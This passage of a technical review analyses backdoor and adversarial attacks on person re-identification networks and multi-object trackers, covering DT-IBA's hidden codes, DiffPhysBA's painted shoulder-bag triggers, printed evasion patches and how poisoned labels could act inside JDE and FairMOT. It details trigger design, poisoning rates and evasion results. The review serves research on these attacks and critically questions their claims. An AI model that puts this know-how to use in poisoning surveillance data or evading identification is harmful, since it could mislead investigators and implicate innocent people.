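| PCB | 95.43 (96.70) | 95.26 | 1.84 | 93.49 (92.73) | 91.02 | 1.66 |
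| HRNet-18 | 96.61 (97.77) | 85.10 | 9.79 | 98.19 (93.76) | 91.29 | 0.49 |

On Market-1501, ASR for the first four methods ranged from 91.86% to 99.91%, including versions built on the larger ResNet-101. FastReID on ResNet-101 had the lowest ASR there and also on DukeMTMC-reID, where its ASR was 80.43% and its BA fell by five percentage points. In the other tests, BA fell by less than two points and sometimes rose.

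On Market-1501, the hidden code has little effect on networks without a backdoor. They still put the right person in the top ten for 95% to 99% of triggered queries, at most 1.6 points below their accuracy on clean queries. On DukeMTMC-reID the gap is 7 to 12 points, so the pixel changes alone reduce accuracy somewhat there. On both datasets, the backdoor accounts for most of the fall in rank-10 accuracy.

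The mAP on triggered queries better shows how thoroughly the network fails to find the person. For the first four methods, it was between 0.23% and 0.48% on Market-1501. If a gallery held 16,000 pictures, 15 of them of Ana, and the system sorted it at random, the expected mAP would be between 0.1% and 0.2%. Ana's real pictures are therefore scattered through the ranking, rather than just pushed below the top ten, almost as if the network had no information about her.

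Sun and colleagues also tested BadHash, Hu and colleagues' image-retrieval attack, at a poisoning rate of 38.8%. FastReID, BoT and AGW still found the right person in the top ten for 54% to 57% of triggered queries. The comparison favours DT-IBA because BadHash leaves the labels correct and suits networks that output hash codes, as Sun and colleagues partly acknowledge. They could compare DT-IBA with older attacks such as BadNets only on evasion, because those attacks cannot target an identity outside the training set.

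### Changing the code

In tests, a 64-bit code gave a lower ASR than a 128-bit one, probably because it can't hold enough information about the person. Codes longer than 128 bits also did worse. Sun and colleagues attribute this to image damage, since a longer message requires larger changes to the pixels.

A variant of the attack skipped the hashing step and added the reference photograph's 2,048 raw feature values directly to the pixels. The network still lost accuracy on the altered pictures, but the attack success rate was only 12.7%, even though the pictures contained the target's features.

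Another test replaced the information from the reference photograph with random noise. At a poisoning rate of 38.8%, ASR was only 0.83%, no better than chance. A random top ten drawn from the 750 people in the test set would include the target 1.3% of the time. So the faint pattern isn't enough by itself to force a match, and the information encoded in it matters.

### Thousands of altered pictures

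A poisoning rate of 37.5% comes to about 4,850 of the 12,936 training pictures in Market-1501 and about 6,200 of the 16,522 in DukeMTMC-reID. These are estimates because Sun and colleagues don't define the rate, though they write that the user receives both poisoned and clean samples. If the altered pictures are extra copies and the rate is their share of the enlarged dataset, Market-1501 would need about 7,760 altered pictures.

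One of their tests raises the poisoning rate to 75%, which is hard to reconcile with the description of the method. Even-numbered people supply only about half of the training pictures, so the test must have used some pictures more than once or altered pictures of odd-numbered people too. Nearly doubling the rate didn't help much. For one network, raising it from 38.8% to 75% increased ASR from 91.86% to 96.94%, while BA stayed at or above 96.73%.

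By comparison, the clean-label attack by Gao and colleagues altered only 60 pictures. DT-IBA probably needs far more because the network has to learn hundreds of codes, whereas in a BadNets attack it learns the same pattern from every altered picture. If the 4,850 pictures are spread evenly over 375 targets, each code appears in only about 13 of them.

Only someone who controls most of a dataset, such as its publisher, could realistically reach a poisoning rate this high. Sun and colleagues report that ASR falls as the rate falls, so someone who contributes a few hundred pictures to a larger collection would have a weaker attack, if it worked at all.

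The wrong labels are also easier to see than the triggers. Sun and colleagues argue that DT-IBA is stealthy because it adds only "a few images" to each target identity, whereas an all-to-one attack at the same rate would add thousands to one person. The comparison is fair, but "a few" understates the change. An identity in Market-1501 has about 17 training pictures on average. If 13 altered pictures were added, more than four in ten of those labelled as Dev would show somebody else. A buyer who sorted the dataset by identity and looked at a handful of people would probably notice, however well the codes were hidden.

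### Did the target's own pictures carry the code?

The ASR figures look like proof that a hidden code can make Ana's picture match Ben's. Whether they are depends on what the gallery contained. Sun and colleagues state the goal of the attack in two conditions. Write $f'$ for the backdoored network and $T(x,\hat{y})$ for picture $x$ with the code of target $\hat{y}$ hidden in it. For a query $x_i$ of person $y_i$ and a gallery picture $x_t$ of person $y_t$, the conditions are

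$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Rank}\bigl(f'(T(x_i,\hat{y}),\,x_t)\bigr) &> K && \text{if } y_i = y_t,\\
\mathrm{Rank}\bigl(f'(T(x_i,\hat{y}),\,T(x_t,\hat{y}))\bigr) &\le K && \text{if } y_i \ne y_t,
\end{aligned}
$$

where $K$ is 10 in the experiments. The upper condition is evasion: Ana's triggered picture should not find her clean ones. The lower condition is the false match, and there the code is hidden in both pictures. Nothing in it requires Ana's picture to match a clean picture of Ben.

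In the paper's description of the attack in use, the backdoor makes the network "retrieve the images of the same target ID with the trigger", which agrees with the formula. Other passages contain a stronger claim. According to the introduction, for example, the network will recognise the altered picture as the person in the reference photograph, without requiring a trigger on that person's stored pictures.

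The published scoring procedure doesn't specify whether the gallery pictures of the target are clean. It takes a "poisoned test set" as input and counts a success when at least one of the top ten pictures really shows the target. This rules out one kind of false success, in which the list contains only a third person with the same trigger, but pictures of Ben would still count if they had Ben's own code hidden in them. The paper links to no code that could be used to check this, and it gives no separate result for clean pictures of the target.

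Some of the results are easier to explain if the gallery pictures did carry the code. Market-1501 has 3,368 queries, so an ASR of 99.91% means that three failed. Five networks, built on three methods and two sizes of ResNet, had exactly this score, and three networks tied at 93.36% on DukeMTMC-reID. These ties suggest that some queries could not succeed under the test's rules and that all the others did. If each network had to infer a stranger's appearance from a new code, the networks should have made different mistakes.

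In those five networks, ASR was also higher than BA. With BoT, for instance, a picture of Ana with Ben's code found Ben 99.91% of the time, while an ordinary clean query found the right person 98.72% of the time. Taken at face value, this would mean that a 128-bit summary of Ben worked better than a real photograph of him. The benchmark's rules may explain part of the gap. They exclude pictures of the query's own person from the same camera, which are the easiest to find, but may not have excluded such pictures of the target. A simpler explanation would be that the query and the picture it found both carried the same code.

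It is also unclear how much a code reveals about the target. The journal version describes a trained layer that compresses the features, but it also names MD5 as the hash function. MD5 is a standard algorithm that gives an unrelated 128-bit code after even a tiny change to its input. If the researchers used it, two photographs of Ben would have unrelated codes, neither code would reveal anything about his looks to the network, and only pictures with the same code could match reliably. The use of triplet loss suggests a trained layer, since training can't make MD5 produce similar codes for similar faces or clothes.

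None of this proves that the gallery pictures contained the trigger, but the published results don't establish that the attack forces a match to a clean picture of the target. In *DiffPhysBA*, a later paper from the same group, Sun and colleagues set a clearer goal by writing the target's gallery picture without a trigger. The evidence for evasion in DT-IBA is much stronger. The formula compares the triggered query with clean pictures of the same person, and the very low mAP can't come from a few triggered pictures filling the top of the list.

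### Who could edit the picture

Sun and colleagues argue that the attack is a threat because many developers train on other people's data. A network trained on DT-IBA's poisoned images passes the usual accuracy test, and the defences they tried largely failed to stop the attack. They also think the all-to-unknown scenario applies to face recognition and other open-set tasks, where earlier studies often assumed that the target was in the training data.

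These arguments concern planting the backdoor. To use it, the attacker must also edit a digital picture after the camera has taken it and before the re-ID network processes it. Sun and colleagues themselves say in *DiffPhysBA* that outsiders can't do this, and they list DT-IBA among the attacks that don't work with physical objects. StegaStamp's codes can survive printing, but in that case the whole photograph is printed. DT-IBA computes its changes for one particular picture, including the background, and Ana can't wear a pattern that depends on how the next camera will frame her.

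The journal version assumes that the attacker may submit any image to the trained network as a query. This would suit a search service that accepts uploads, but an attacker who ran the search himself would mostly be the one misled. The attack would matter more if he gave the picture to someone else. For example, an investigator might receive a photograph of Ana containing the trigger from a supposed witness, search for her and find none of her real appearances. The experiments leave in doubt whether the search would return clean pictures of Ben instead.

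If the false match requires Ben's stored pictures to also contain the code, the attacker needs write access to the gallery. Someone with that access could delete Ana's pictures or change the names attached to them without a backdoor. DT-IBA would still have one advantage over such tampering, because an operator who opened the edited files would see the right people in them.

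## Bags, hats and clothing as physical triggers

A pedestrian can't edit a surveillance camera's images, so the invisible codes that Sun and colleagues used in DT-IBA wouldn't work as triggers there. For *DiffPhysBA*, Sun and colleagues chose a purple shoulder bag as the trigger because a pedestrian could carry it.

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) had already tested physical triggers on faces in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. They photographed ten volunteers with seven ordinary objects, including sunglasses, a bandana, stickers and clip-on earrings, and used some of the photographs to poison face classifiers. With a quarter of the training data poisoned, six of the objects made the classifiers give the attacker's label to between 81% and 100% of new pictures. The earrings worked on only 58% to 85% and lowered accuracy on clean faces. They were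 less effective because the networks relied mostly on the middle of the face. When the researchers digitally moved the earrings there, the success rate rose from 69% to 99%. A bag on the far shoulder, half hidden behind the body, might fail in re-ID for a similar reason.

Wenger and colleagues also pasted pictures of sunglasses and bandanas into the training photographs, and the real objects then activated the backdoor about as often as the pasted ones. If this worked as well in re-ID, an attacker would not need to photograph hundreds of people with the bag. But the face pictures were mostly well-lit, straight-on headshots, while pedestrian crops are small and show people from all sides. When Sun and colleagues pasted a bag into pedestrian pictures, real bags later produced a forced match in only 43.80% of tests.

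An attacker could also use as the trigger something that people in the dataset already wear, without editing the images. According to Sun and colleagues, the recorded attributes of pedestrians are too limited for this. When they tried it on Market-1501, it reduced benign accuracy.

### Painting a bag into the training pictures

DiffPhysBA adds the bag to a pedestrian's picture with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a picture remains. The attacker uses an existing model without retraining it, and gives it the pedestrian's picture, a picture of the bag and a short caption, such as "a purple bag".

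A program called MMPose locates the person's joints. The software then draws a box around the area from the shoulder to the wrist, and the generator paints the bag inside it, so the bag hangs roughly where a real one would, whichever way the person is facing.

General-purpose generators aren't trained on small surveillance crops, so the bag can look as if someone had cut it out of another photograph. To correct this, Sun and colleagues steer the generator with an ordinary re-ID network that still has its classifier. During the denoising, the software estimates what the finished picture will look like, feeds that estimate $\hat{x}_0$ to the re-ID network and computes a loss:

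$$L = \lambda_{\mathrm{id}}\Bigl[H\bigl(y, F(\hat{x}_0)\bigr) + \sum_i H\bigl(y, F_i(\hat{x}_0)\bigr)\Bigr] + \lambda_{\mathrm{face}}\,L_{\mathrm{face}}.$$

Here $y$ is the person's true identity and $H$ is cross-entropy. $F$ predicts the identity from the whole picture, and $F_i$ predicts it from the $i$-th of several horizontal strips. $L_{\mathrm{face}}$ applies when the edit affects the face, and the two $\lambda$ values are weights. The loss is low when the network can still recognise the person from the whole picture and from each strip. The software uses the gradient of the loss to steer the generator's next step towards a picture with a lower loss.

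The loss used for this guidance penalises a painted bag that makes the wearer harder to recognise, for example because the generator has painted over half of a jacket. This could plausibly remove flaws that a victim network would otherwise learn as part of the trigger but that real bags don't have. Sun and colleagues say that the guidance makes the painted bag resemble a real one, but the loss doesn't compare the two.

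To test whether each step helps, they trained the re-ID network PCB on three versions of the poisoned Market-1501 data and tried real bags on each trained model. Figures are percentages.

| Bag in the training pictures | BA | ASR with a real bag |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted | 95.04 | 43.80 |
| Painted without guidance | 97.03 | 57.92 |
| Painted with guidance | 95.16 | 69.40 |

Painting the bag instead of pasting it added 14 percentage points, and guidance added another 11. Guidance hardly changed the pictures' realism, at least as measured by FID, a standard score for how far generated pictures differ from real ones. FID fell from 0.0159 for pasted bags to 0.00574 for painted ones, and to 0.00571 with guidance. PCB recognises people from horizontal strips, as the guidance does, so the guidance may suit PCB unusually well. The comparison does not cover the other networks.

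### What happened with real bags

For the main experiments, Sun and colleagues painted bags into 20% of the training pictures (about 2,590 in Market-1501). They trained six networks on each of two datasets, Market-1501 and MSMT17. Four of them, AGW, BoT, PCB and HRNet-18, had also been attacked in the DT-IBA tests. The other two, Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt, are newer general-purpose designs. When the test pictures also had painted bags, ASR was 95.69% to 96.76% on Market-1501 and 87.21% to 94.12% on MSMT17.

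The physical test set has 2,478 pictures of 141 volunteers, taken indoors and outdoors, with and without a purple shoulder bag. The table below gives rank-10 for searches with pictures of bag wearers, without and then with a backdoor, followed by ASR, all as percentages.

| Network | Market-1501: rank-10, clean network | Rank-10, backdoored | ASR | MSMT17: rank-10, clean network | Rank-10, backdoored | ASR |
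|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 61.19 | 7.46 | 94.40 | 49.81 | 24.72 | 85.58 |
| ConvNeXt | 52.98 | 11.19 | 91.79 | 39.81 | 22.45 | 84.90 |
| AGW | 15.25 | 6.40 | 82.30 | 46.63 | 21.00 | 89.18 |
| BoT | 19.02 | 6.97 | 84.12 | 46.63 | 43.55 | 69.40 |
| PCB | 52.42 | 14.18 | 69.40 | 50.19 | 14.90 | 82.26 |
| HRNet-18 | 53.36 | 16.60 | 82.46 | 55.97 | 13.06 | 81.72 |

The best evidence for evasion comes from Swin, ConvNeXt, PCB and HRNet-18 trained on Market-1501. The clean networks found the bag wearer in more than half of the searches, while the backdoored ones did so in at most 17%. Both were tested on people with bags, so the slight change a bag makes to anyone's appearance can't explain the difference.

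The backdoors were harder to hide on MSMT17 than on Market-1501, where benign accuracy fell by less than three percentage points for every network. On MSMT17 it fell from 84.17% to 67.34% for AGW and from 72.40% to 52.57% for HRNet-18. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect would notice losses of that size.

Adding more painted bags does not necessarily help the attacker. When Sun and colleagues varied the poisoning rate, digital ASR stayed above 95%, while physical ASR declined somewhat at higher rates but stayed above 50%. They think the networks overfitted to the painted bags, which would mean the networks learned details that a real bag lacks.

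Hats and shoes were tested only digitally, with ASRs of 91.20% and 94.42%, compared with 95.78% for bags in the same test. PCB's ASR fell by 26 points between painted and real bags, so the digital figures are a poor guide to how a real hat would perform. A hat also covers fewer pixels than a shoulder bag, and cameras mounted high on a wall see shoes from an awkward angle.

### Networks that were already failing

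On Market-1501, the clean versions of AGW and BoT had rank-10 accuracy of only 15% and 19%, and the attack reduced this to 6% to 7%. If the gallery contained the 141 volunteers in equal numbers and nobody else, a randomly ordered list would put the right person in the top ten about 7% of the time, so the attack may well have removed what little accuracy these networks had. The drop is less of a success for evasion than it looks, because an operator would hardly have relied on these networks even before the attack.

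AGW and BoT have some of the best scores on the ordinary Market-1501 test, so it is odd that they did so badly here. They may have been run on a different test. In the Market-1501 half of the table, nine of the twelve percentages for the other four networks match a whole number of searches out of 268, such as 253 out of 268 for Swin's ASR. Five of the six percentages for AGW and BoT match a whole number out of 531, and none of the six fits 268. The paper describes only one physical test set. If AGW and BoT had different queries, and perhaps a different gallery, their figures are not comparable with the rest.

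The paper's tables contain other errors. After training on MSMT17, AGW and BoT have identical clean rank-10 and mAP scores on the physical test, which is unlikely for two separately trained networks. The backdoored Swin network's mAP is 86.23%, more than four times the clean network's, although its rank-10 is half as high. Another table gives Swin's physical ASR on MSMT17 as 83.20%, not 85.58%. None of these errors undermines the large falls in rank-10 on Market-1501, but differences of a few points between networks are not very reliable.

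### Wearers whom the network still found

A forced match doesn't hide the wearer if their own pictures still rank near the top of the results. The backdoored BoT model trained on MSMT17 returned the attacker's target in the top ten in 69.40% of searches, but it still returned the wearer in 43.55%, only slightly below the clean network's 46.63%. The first two percentages add up to 112.95%, so both people appeared in the top ten in at least 12.95% of searches.

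The same thing happened in a larger test with computer-generated pedestrians. Because re-ID networks do badly at unfamiliar sites, Sun and colleagues also trained Swin and PCB on ClonedPerson, a dataset of virtual people, and tested them on 1,200 pictures of 50 other virtual people with and without a purple bag. Using virtual people for both removed much of the difference between training and test pictures, and the clean networks did well, with rank-10 around 90%.

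| Network | Trigger in the test | Rank-10, clean network | Rank-10, backdoored | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | Bag painted by the generator | 84.83 | 8.75 | 91.33 |
| Swin | Bag modelled in 3D | 89.81 | 86.34 | 56.01 |
| PCB | Bag painted by the generator | 83.82 | 2.84 | 97.01 |
| PCB | Bag modelled in 3D | 91.20 | 86.81 | 66.44 |

The attack worked with painted bags as it had on the other datasets, but modelled bags produced almost no evasion. Swin's mAP fell only from 62.45% to 61.68%, so the wearer's pictures ranked about as high as before.

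Sun and colleagues conclude from the ASR column that modelled bags also activate the backdoor. The bag probably has some effect, because PCB's mAP fell from 64.98% to 56.71%. But ASR is a weak measure in such a small test. If the 50 virtual people had equal numbers of pictures, a random top ten would include any given target about 18% of the time. A clean network could score higher if the target resembled some of the others. The paper leaves the clean networks' ASR blank in all its tables, so nobody can tell how much of the 56% ASR comes from the backdoor.

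Evasion failed with the modelled bags, in the only experiment where the clean network was good at finding people who carried the bag and the generator had not produced the trigger. The difference between painted and modelled bags suggests that the networks partly learned to recognise the generator's style of painting, although a modelled bag isn't a real bag and the volunteers' results suggest otherwise.

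### Where the target's pictures came from

A purple bag is a fixed trigger, so the network can only learn to connect it with someone in the training data. The volunteers, however, were not in Market-1501 or MSMT17. For the search to return a target, the gallery must have contained that person's pictures. *DiffPhysBA* does not say in its main text who the target was or how those pictures got there, and it leaves the details of the test sets to an appendix.

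The researchers may have added pictures of the training target to the gallery. If so, an ASR of 94% would be strong evidence that the trigger forces a match, but only to someone from a public dataset, whom an attacker would rarely want to impersonate.

The target could also be a volunteer whose gallery pictures include the bag. ASR would then largely measure whether bag wearers match each other, as Le Roux and colleagues found for faces with a common trigger. Even an untampered network might make some of these matches, since the pictures would all show a purple bag. However, the formula for the attack's goal is evidence against the target having the bag, because it represents the target's picture without a trigger.

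If the target was a volunteer without a bag, the network could not have learned the connection from the public training data. The attack success rates are so high that this was probably not the case, unless the researchers also trained on pictures of the volunteer.

In the main text, Sun and colleagues write that the network should recognise anyone with the bag as the target, but they do not explain how the attacker labels the 20% of pictures that contain a painted bag. If all 2,590 altered pictures in Market-1501 had the same target's label, that identity would have about 150 times the average of 17 pictures, and nearly all of them would show other people. Anyone who counted the pictures for each identity would notice the problem, however realistic the bags were. Sun and colleagues measured stealth by comparing each altered picture with its original, which cannot detect it.

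Evasion also depends on the gallery. Swin's rank-10 accuracy fell to 7.46%, which suggests that the wearers' stored pictures mostly showed them without the bag. If those pictures had included the bag, the shared trigger should have helped the network match them.

### Strangers with similar bags

A physical trigger has to be an object that attracts no suspicion, and other people own such objects. Suppose the trigger is a purple shoulder bag and 50,000 people pass through a station every day. If one in 2,000 of them carries such a bag, 25 strangers a day would activate the backdoor without knowing it.

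In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) argue that a trigger that works for everyone is of little use in face recognition, because an innocent employee in the same sunglasses would eventually set it off and report the fault. They therefore designed their attack to work for only one particular wearer.

In Dao and colleagues' experiments, the attacker makes faint changes to some pictures of the target and leaves the labels correct. None of the training pictures contain the sunglasses. In the most successful version, the attacker computes the changes so that training on the altered pictures adjusts the network in nearly the same way as training on pictures of the wearer in sunglasses, labelled as the target. When the attacker altered 10% of the target's pictures at the stronger of two settings, the network labelled between 97.8% and 100%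 of the wearer's pictures in sunglasses as the target, across five pairs of people. An equivalent attack on animal pictures, with a tennis ball beside a cat, succeeded at most 36.3% of the time. Dao and colleagues think sunglasses work better because they hide the eyes, which the network would otherwise use. A shoulder bag hides part of a coat, so it would probably work better than the tennis ball but less well than the sunglasses.

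Even this narrower attack sometimes activated by accident, when other objects or people made the network give the target's label. Dao and colleagues call this a key limitation. They added terms to the attack's loss that make the network respond less to the trigger on the wrong people. An attacker could try the same against re-ID, but would need pictures of the intended wearer with the bag, and the target would have to be in the training data.

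False matches can occur without any poisoning. For one of the five pairs, an untampered network identified the wearer as the target in 26.21% of the pictures with sunglasses. Dao and colleagues suspect that the target's ordinary eyeglasses were similar in shape. When they removed training pictures with strong features of the trigger, the success rate fell drastically. The equivalent in re-ID would be a target who often carries a purple bag. This is another reason to want the clean networks' ASR from *DiffPhysBA*.

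In *DiffPhysBA*, anyone wearing the bag activates the backdoor by design. The paper's main text reports no test with similar objects, such as a purple backpack or a blue shoulder bag. In a crop of 256 by 128 pixels, a bag may be little more than a patch of colour with a strap, so near copies would probably activate the backdoor too. A rarer object would cause fewer accidental activations, but witnesses and camera operators would remember it more easily.

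Accidental triggering might take longer to expose a backdoor in re-ID than in face recognition. If a face-recognition entry system addresses an employee by the chief executive's name, the employee knows at once that something has gone wrong. A traveller who happens to carry the trigger bag never sees the re-ID search results. The operator does, but a list of strangers who all have purple bags looks like an ordinary mistake by a system that relies heavily on clothing and accessories.

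### Printed patterns that need no poisoned data

An attacker who cannot alter the training data can instead wear something designed to cause errors in a network without a backdoor. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* describes advPattern (2019) as the first physical attack of this kind on re-ID. advPattern generated printable patterns for evading a search or impersonating a chosen person. Printed clothing can also hide people from the detector, so no crop of them reaches the re-ID network.

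The 2026 study trains a second network, the generator, to produce the patterns. The generator takes a picture of the wearer, and one of the target if there is one, and outputs a patch in a single pass, whereas older methods ran a new optimisation for each target. During training, the software pastes the patch at random positions, warps and blurs it, and adjusts the generator so that the re-ID network's embedding moves away from the wearer's. The researchers trained the generator against OSNet, a compact re-ID network, then tested the patches on a ResNet-50 network that was not used in training. The table gives mAP on pedestrian pictures, in percent.

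| Patch on the query | OSNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 72 |
| Random | 75 | 68 |
| Designed for evasion | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Designed for evasion, natural-looking | 5 | 43 |

The ordinary patch is very effective even against a network that the attacker has not seen, though the two networks were trained on the same dataset with the same losses. However, its harsh texture attracts attention and is hard to print. To make a more natural-looking patch, the researchers edited a diffusion model's compressed representation of an image and used the model to turn the result into a picture. This patch worked well on OSNet but was much less effective on ResNet-50. Shrinking the patch by a factor of three also weakened the attack, raising mAP from 0.3% to 60%.

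These tests used patches pasted digitally into dataset images. Warping and blurring the patches should help them work on real fabric, but the study didn't film anyone wearing them. *DiffPhysBA* has better physical evidence, though it has other problems.

Impersonation was much harder than evasion here as well. On faces, the patch raised the wearer's average similarity to the target from 0.18 to 0.48 with FaceNet. The wearer's similarity to their own pictures fell only from 0.75 to 0.69, so it was still higher on average than their similarity to the target. Similarity to the target passed the study's threshold in 27% of attempts.

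Attackers rarely know which network a camera operator uses, so much of the current work tries to make attacks transfer between networks. In *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion*, Bian, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a model that relates images to text, aiming to disrupt a person's visible attributes more completely than earlier attacks did. A backdoor avoids part of this difficulty. The same poisoned pictures worked on six network designs, even though the attacker knew nothing about the victim's network. The trigger can also be an ordinary bag rather than a garish print.

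Using a bag as a trigger requires access to the training data, and to a large share of it at a poisoning rate of 20%. The attack also depends on the operator's choices for years afterwards. If the operator retrains the network on clean pictures, the bag stops working as a trigger, while a printed pattern that transfers well might still work on the new network. The pattern is easier for someone who only wants to evade one search and doesn't mind looking strange. The bag makes more sense for a dataset supplier who expects many operators to train on the same pictures and wants a trigger that a nearby guard would ignore.

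## How a backdoor could act inside JDE and FairMOT

The re-ID networks in the experiments so far need a separate detector to crop out each person first. This is slow in live video, and it gets slower as a crowd grows, because the re-ID network has to process every crop. A joint detection-and-embedding tracker uses one network to process the whole frame once and output a box and an embedding for each person. Two well-known examples are JDE (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019, *Towards Real-Time Multi-Object Tracking*) and FairMOT (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *FairMOT*). According to Adžemović, JDE processes about four times as many frames per second as variants of Deep SORT, an older tracker with a separate re-ID network.

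A backdoor in such a tracker could affect the boxes, the embeddings or both. Its effect then has to persist through the association step, which often corrects a single bad embedding. The measurements of JDE and FairMOT below come from networks without a backdoor, so what a backdoor would do inside them is an inference from their design.

### One network, two outputs

JDE passes the frame through a backbone, the large shared part of the network that turns pixels into features. It then makes predictions on three grids, whose cells are 32, 16 and 8 pixels wide. Each cell has four template boxes, called anchors. For each anchor, JDE outputs two scores, for person and background, and four corrections to the box, which makes 24 detection numbers per cell. It also outputs one embedding per cell, usually of 512 numbers, to represent the person's identity.

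JDE and FairMOT both train the embedding with identity cross-entropy, as ordinary re-ID networks do, so the arithmetic for Carla's mislabelled picture under cross-entropy also applies to them. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also tried triplet loss in JDE. With the system set to accept 10% of false pairs, the embedding trained with triplet loss accepted 42.2% of true pairs, compared with 88.2% for the one trained with cross-entropy.

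FairMOT does not use anchors. Its backbone produces a grid with one cell for every four pixels in each direction, and the detection output is a heatmap that should peak at the centre of each person. Two other outputs give the size of the box and a small correction to its position. The embedding output computes a vector of 128 numbers (64 in some versions) for every cell, but the tracker uses only the vectors at the peaks.

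FairMOT shrinks each frame to 1088 by 608 pixels, which may make a physical trigger harder to plant. A pedestrian 100 pixels tall in a full high-definition frame shrinks to 56 pixels, or 14 cells of the feature map, and a shoulder bag might cover two or three cells. An ordinary re-ID network resizes a crop of each person, so a distant person fills the picture as much as a near one. A trigger for a tracker would probably have to be larger or closer to the camera than one for a re-ID network.

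Both trackers add up their losses with weights that the network learns. For FairMOT the total is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^{-w_1}L_{\mathrm{det}} + e^{-w_2}L_{\mathrm{id}} + w_1 + w_2\right),$$

where $L_{\mathrm{det}}$ covers the heatmap and boxes, $L_{\mathrm{id}}$ is the identity cross-entropy, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are adjustable numbers. For a given identity loss, the best $w_2$ satisfies $e^{-w_2} = 1/L_{\mathrm{id}}$, so a loss that stays high gets a low weight. If an attacker added false identity labels that the network couldn't fit, and the average identity loss rose from 0.5 to 1.0, training would give identity half its former weight. The tracker would get worse at telling everyone apart, which a buyer might notice. JDE uses the same rule, with a separate weight for each loss on each of its three grids.

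### Where poisoned labels enter

An ordinary re-ID dataset labels each picture only with an identity. A tracking dataset also has bounding boxes, so an attacker can tamper with those as well as the identities. Suppose some people in the training frames carry the trigger.

| Change to the labels of triggered people | Effect on the detection output | Effect on the embedding output |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the box | Learns to treat them as background | Gets no training example of them |
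| Move or resize the box | Learns to put the box in the wrong place | Learns from features at the wrong spot |
| Change the identity | None directly | Learns to link the trigger to another identity |

All three changes also alter the backbone, because both losses adjust its weights.

An attacker's options depend on which dataset they supply. Wang, Zheng and colleagues combined six public datasets, with about 270,000 boxes and 8,700 identities, and Zhang and colleagues used much the same mix. Two of these, ETH and CityPersons, have boxes but no identities, so false labels there could directly affect only detection. CUHK-SYSU, a person-search dataset, supplies about 7,000 of the identities, with roughly eight boxes each. MOT16 has only about 500 identities but 112,000 boxes, because it consists of video. Changing one person's identity label throughout a MOT16 video would therefore mislabel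 more than 200 boxes on average, nearly all of them almost identical.

Zhang and colleagues also pre-trained FairMOT on CrowdHuman, a set of crowd photographs without identity labels, by treating every bounding box as a different person. A supplier of such photographs has no identity labels to falsify but could still delete boxes.

It is uncertain whether a fault planted in one output would affect the other, but the two outputs do affect each other in ordinary training. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues gave all of JDE's losses equal weight, the much larger embedding loss dominated, and the detector's average precision was 6.8%, compared with 83.0% with learned weights. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller conflict in a version of FairMOT with a plain ResNet-34 backbone, where leaving the embedding output untrained raised average precision from 75.1% to 76.1%. They reduced the conflict by using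 a backbone that combines features from many layers.

Those results concern everyone in the picture, while a backdoor should affect only people with the trigger, such as a purple bag. If the attacker changes these people's identity labels but not their boxes, every poisoned frame still trains the detection output to find them, which would work against a leak from embedding to detection. But if the attacker deletes their boxes, both trackers skip the identity loss for them, so nothing in training keeps their embeddings normal. A leak from detection to embedding is therefore more plausible than the reverse. It would matter when the detector still found the person in some frames, perhaps because the bag was half hidden.

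### How the tracker links boxes

Association follows fixed rules outside the network, so an attacker who only poisons data can't change them. For each new frame, FairMOT goes through these steps:

1. A Kalman filter, a standard method of estimating motion, predicts where the box of each existing track should now be.
2. The tracker computes the cosine distance $D_r$ between each track's stored embedding and the embedding of each new detection.
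3. It computes the Mahalanobis distance $D_m$ between the predicted and detected boxes, which measures the gap relative to the filter's uncertainty. If the gap is too large, the tracker sets the distance to infinity and so rules out the pair. This is known as gating.
4. It combines the two distances into a cost, $D = 0.98\,D_r + 0.02\,D_m$.
5. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing of tracks and detections with the lowest total cost. The tracker accepts a pair only if its cost is below 0.4.
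6. In a second pass, the tracker tries to pair the remaining tracks and detections by the overlap of their boxes, with a threshold of 0.5. Overlap here means the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.
7. A detection that is still unpaired starts a new track. The tracker keeps an unpaired track for 30 frames in case the person reappears.

After each match, the tracker updates the stored embedding $\mathbf{e}$ with the new one, $\mathbf{f}$, as a running average:

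$$\mathbf{e}_t = 0.9\,\mathbf{e}_{t-1} + 0.1\,\mathbf{f}_t.$$

Wang, Zheng and colleagues give the default of 0.9 for JDE. Zhou, Ye and colleagues give the same default for FairMOT in *Supplementary Materials for FnF Attack*.

JDE also combines appearance with motion and uses the Hungarian algorithm, but the JDE paper describes only one matching pass per frame, without the second pass based on overlap. A detection must appear in two consecutive frames before it becomes a new track.

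Appearance affects tracking less than one would expect from the 0.98. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, FairMOT made 299 identity switches with the full procedure and 648 with box overlap alone, but IDF1 fell only from 72.8% to 67.2%. The version with the untrained embedding output roughly shows the effect of a backdoor that ruined everyone's embeddings. The tracker still worked but did clearly worse, with switches rising from 435 to 597 and IDF1 falling from 67.2% to 60.4%.

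JDE made 1,544 identity switches on the MOT16 test videos without any attack. Wang, Zheng and colleagues at first suspected its embeddings, but the number hardly changed when they substituted embeddings from a separately trained network. They traced the switches mainly to inaccurate boxes around people who overlapped.

### One person with a trigger

Suppose FairMOT is tracking Ana, the only person in the picture. She moves a purple bag from her hidden side to the side facing the camera. Her embedding changes from its ordinary value $\mathbf{a}$ to a triggered value $\mathbf{t}$. The cosine similarity between the two is 0.2, so the distance is 0.8 and the first pass rejects the match. But Ana has moved only a few pixels since the last frame, so her new box overlaps the predicted one by perhaps 0.8, and the second pass gives her the same identity number.

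The repair also mixes the false embedding into the track's stored vector. After $n$ frames with the trigger, the stored vector is $0.9^n\,\mathbf{a} + (1-0.9^n)\,\mathbf{t}$. After seven frames, $0.9^7$ is about 0.48, so the triggered vector $\mathbf{t}$ has more than half the weight.

| Frames with the trigger | Weight on the true embedding | Distance to Ana with the trigger | Distance to Ana without it |
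|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
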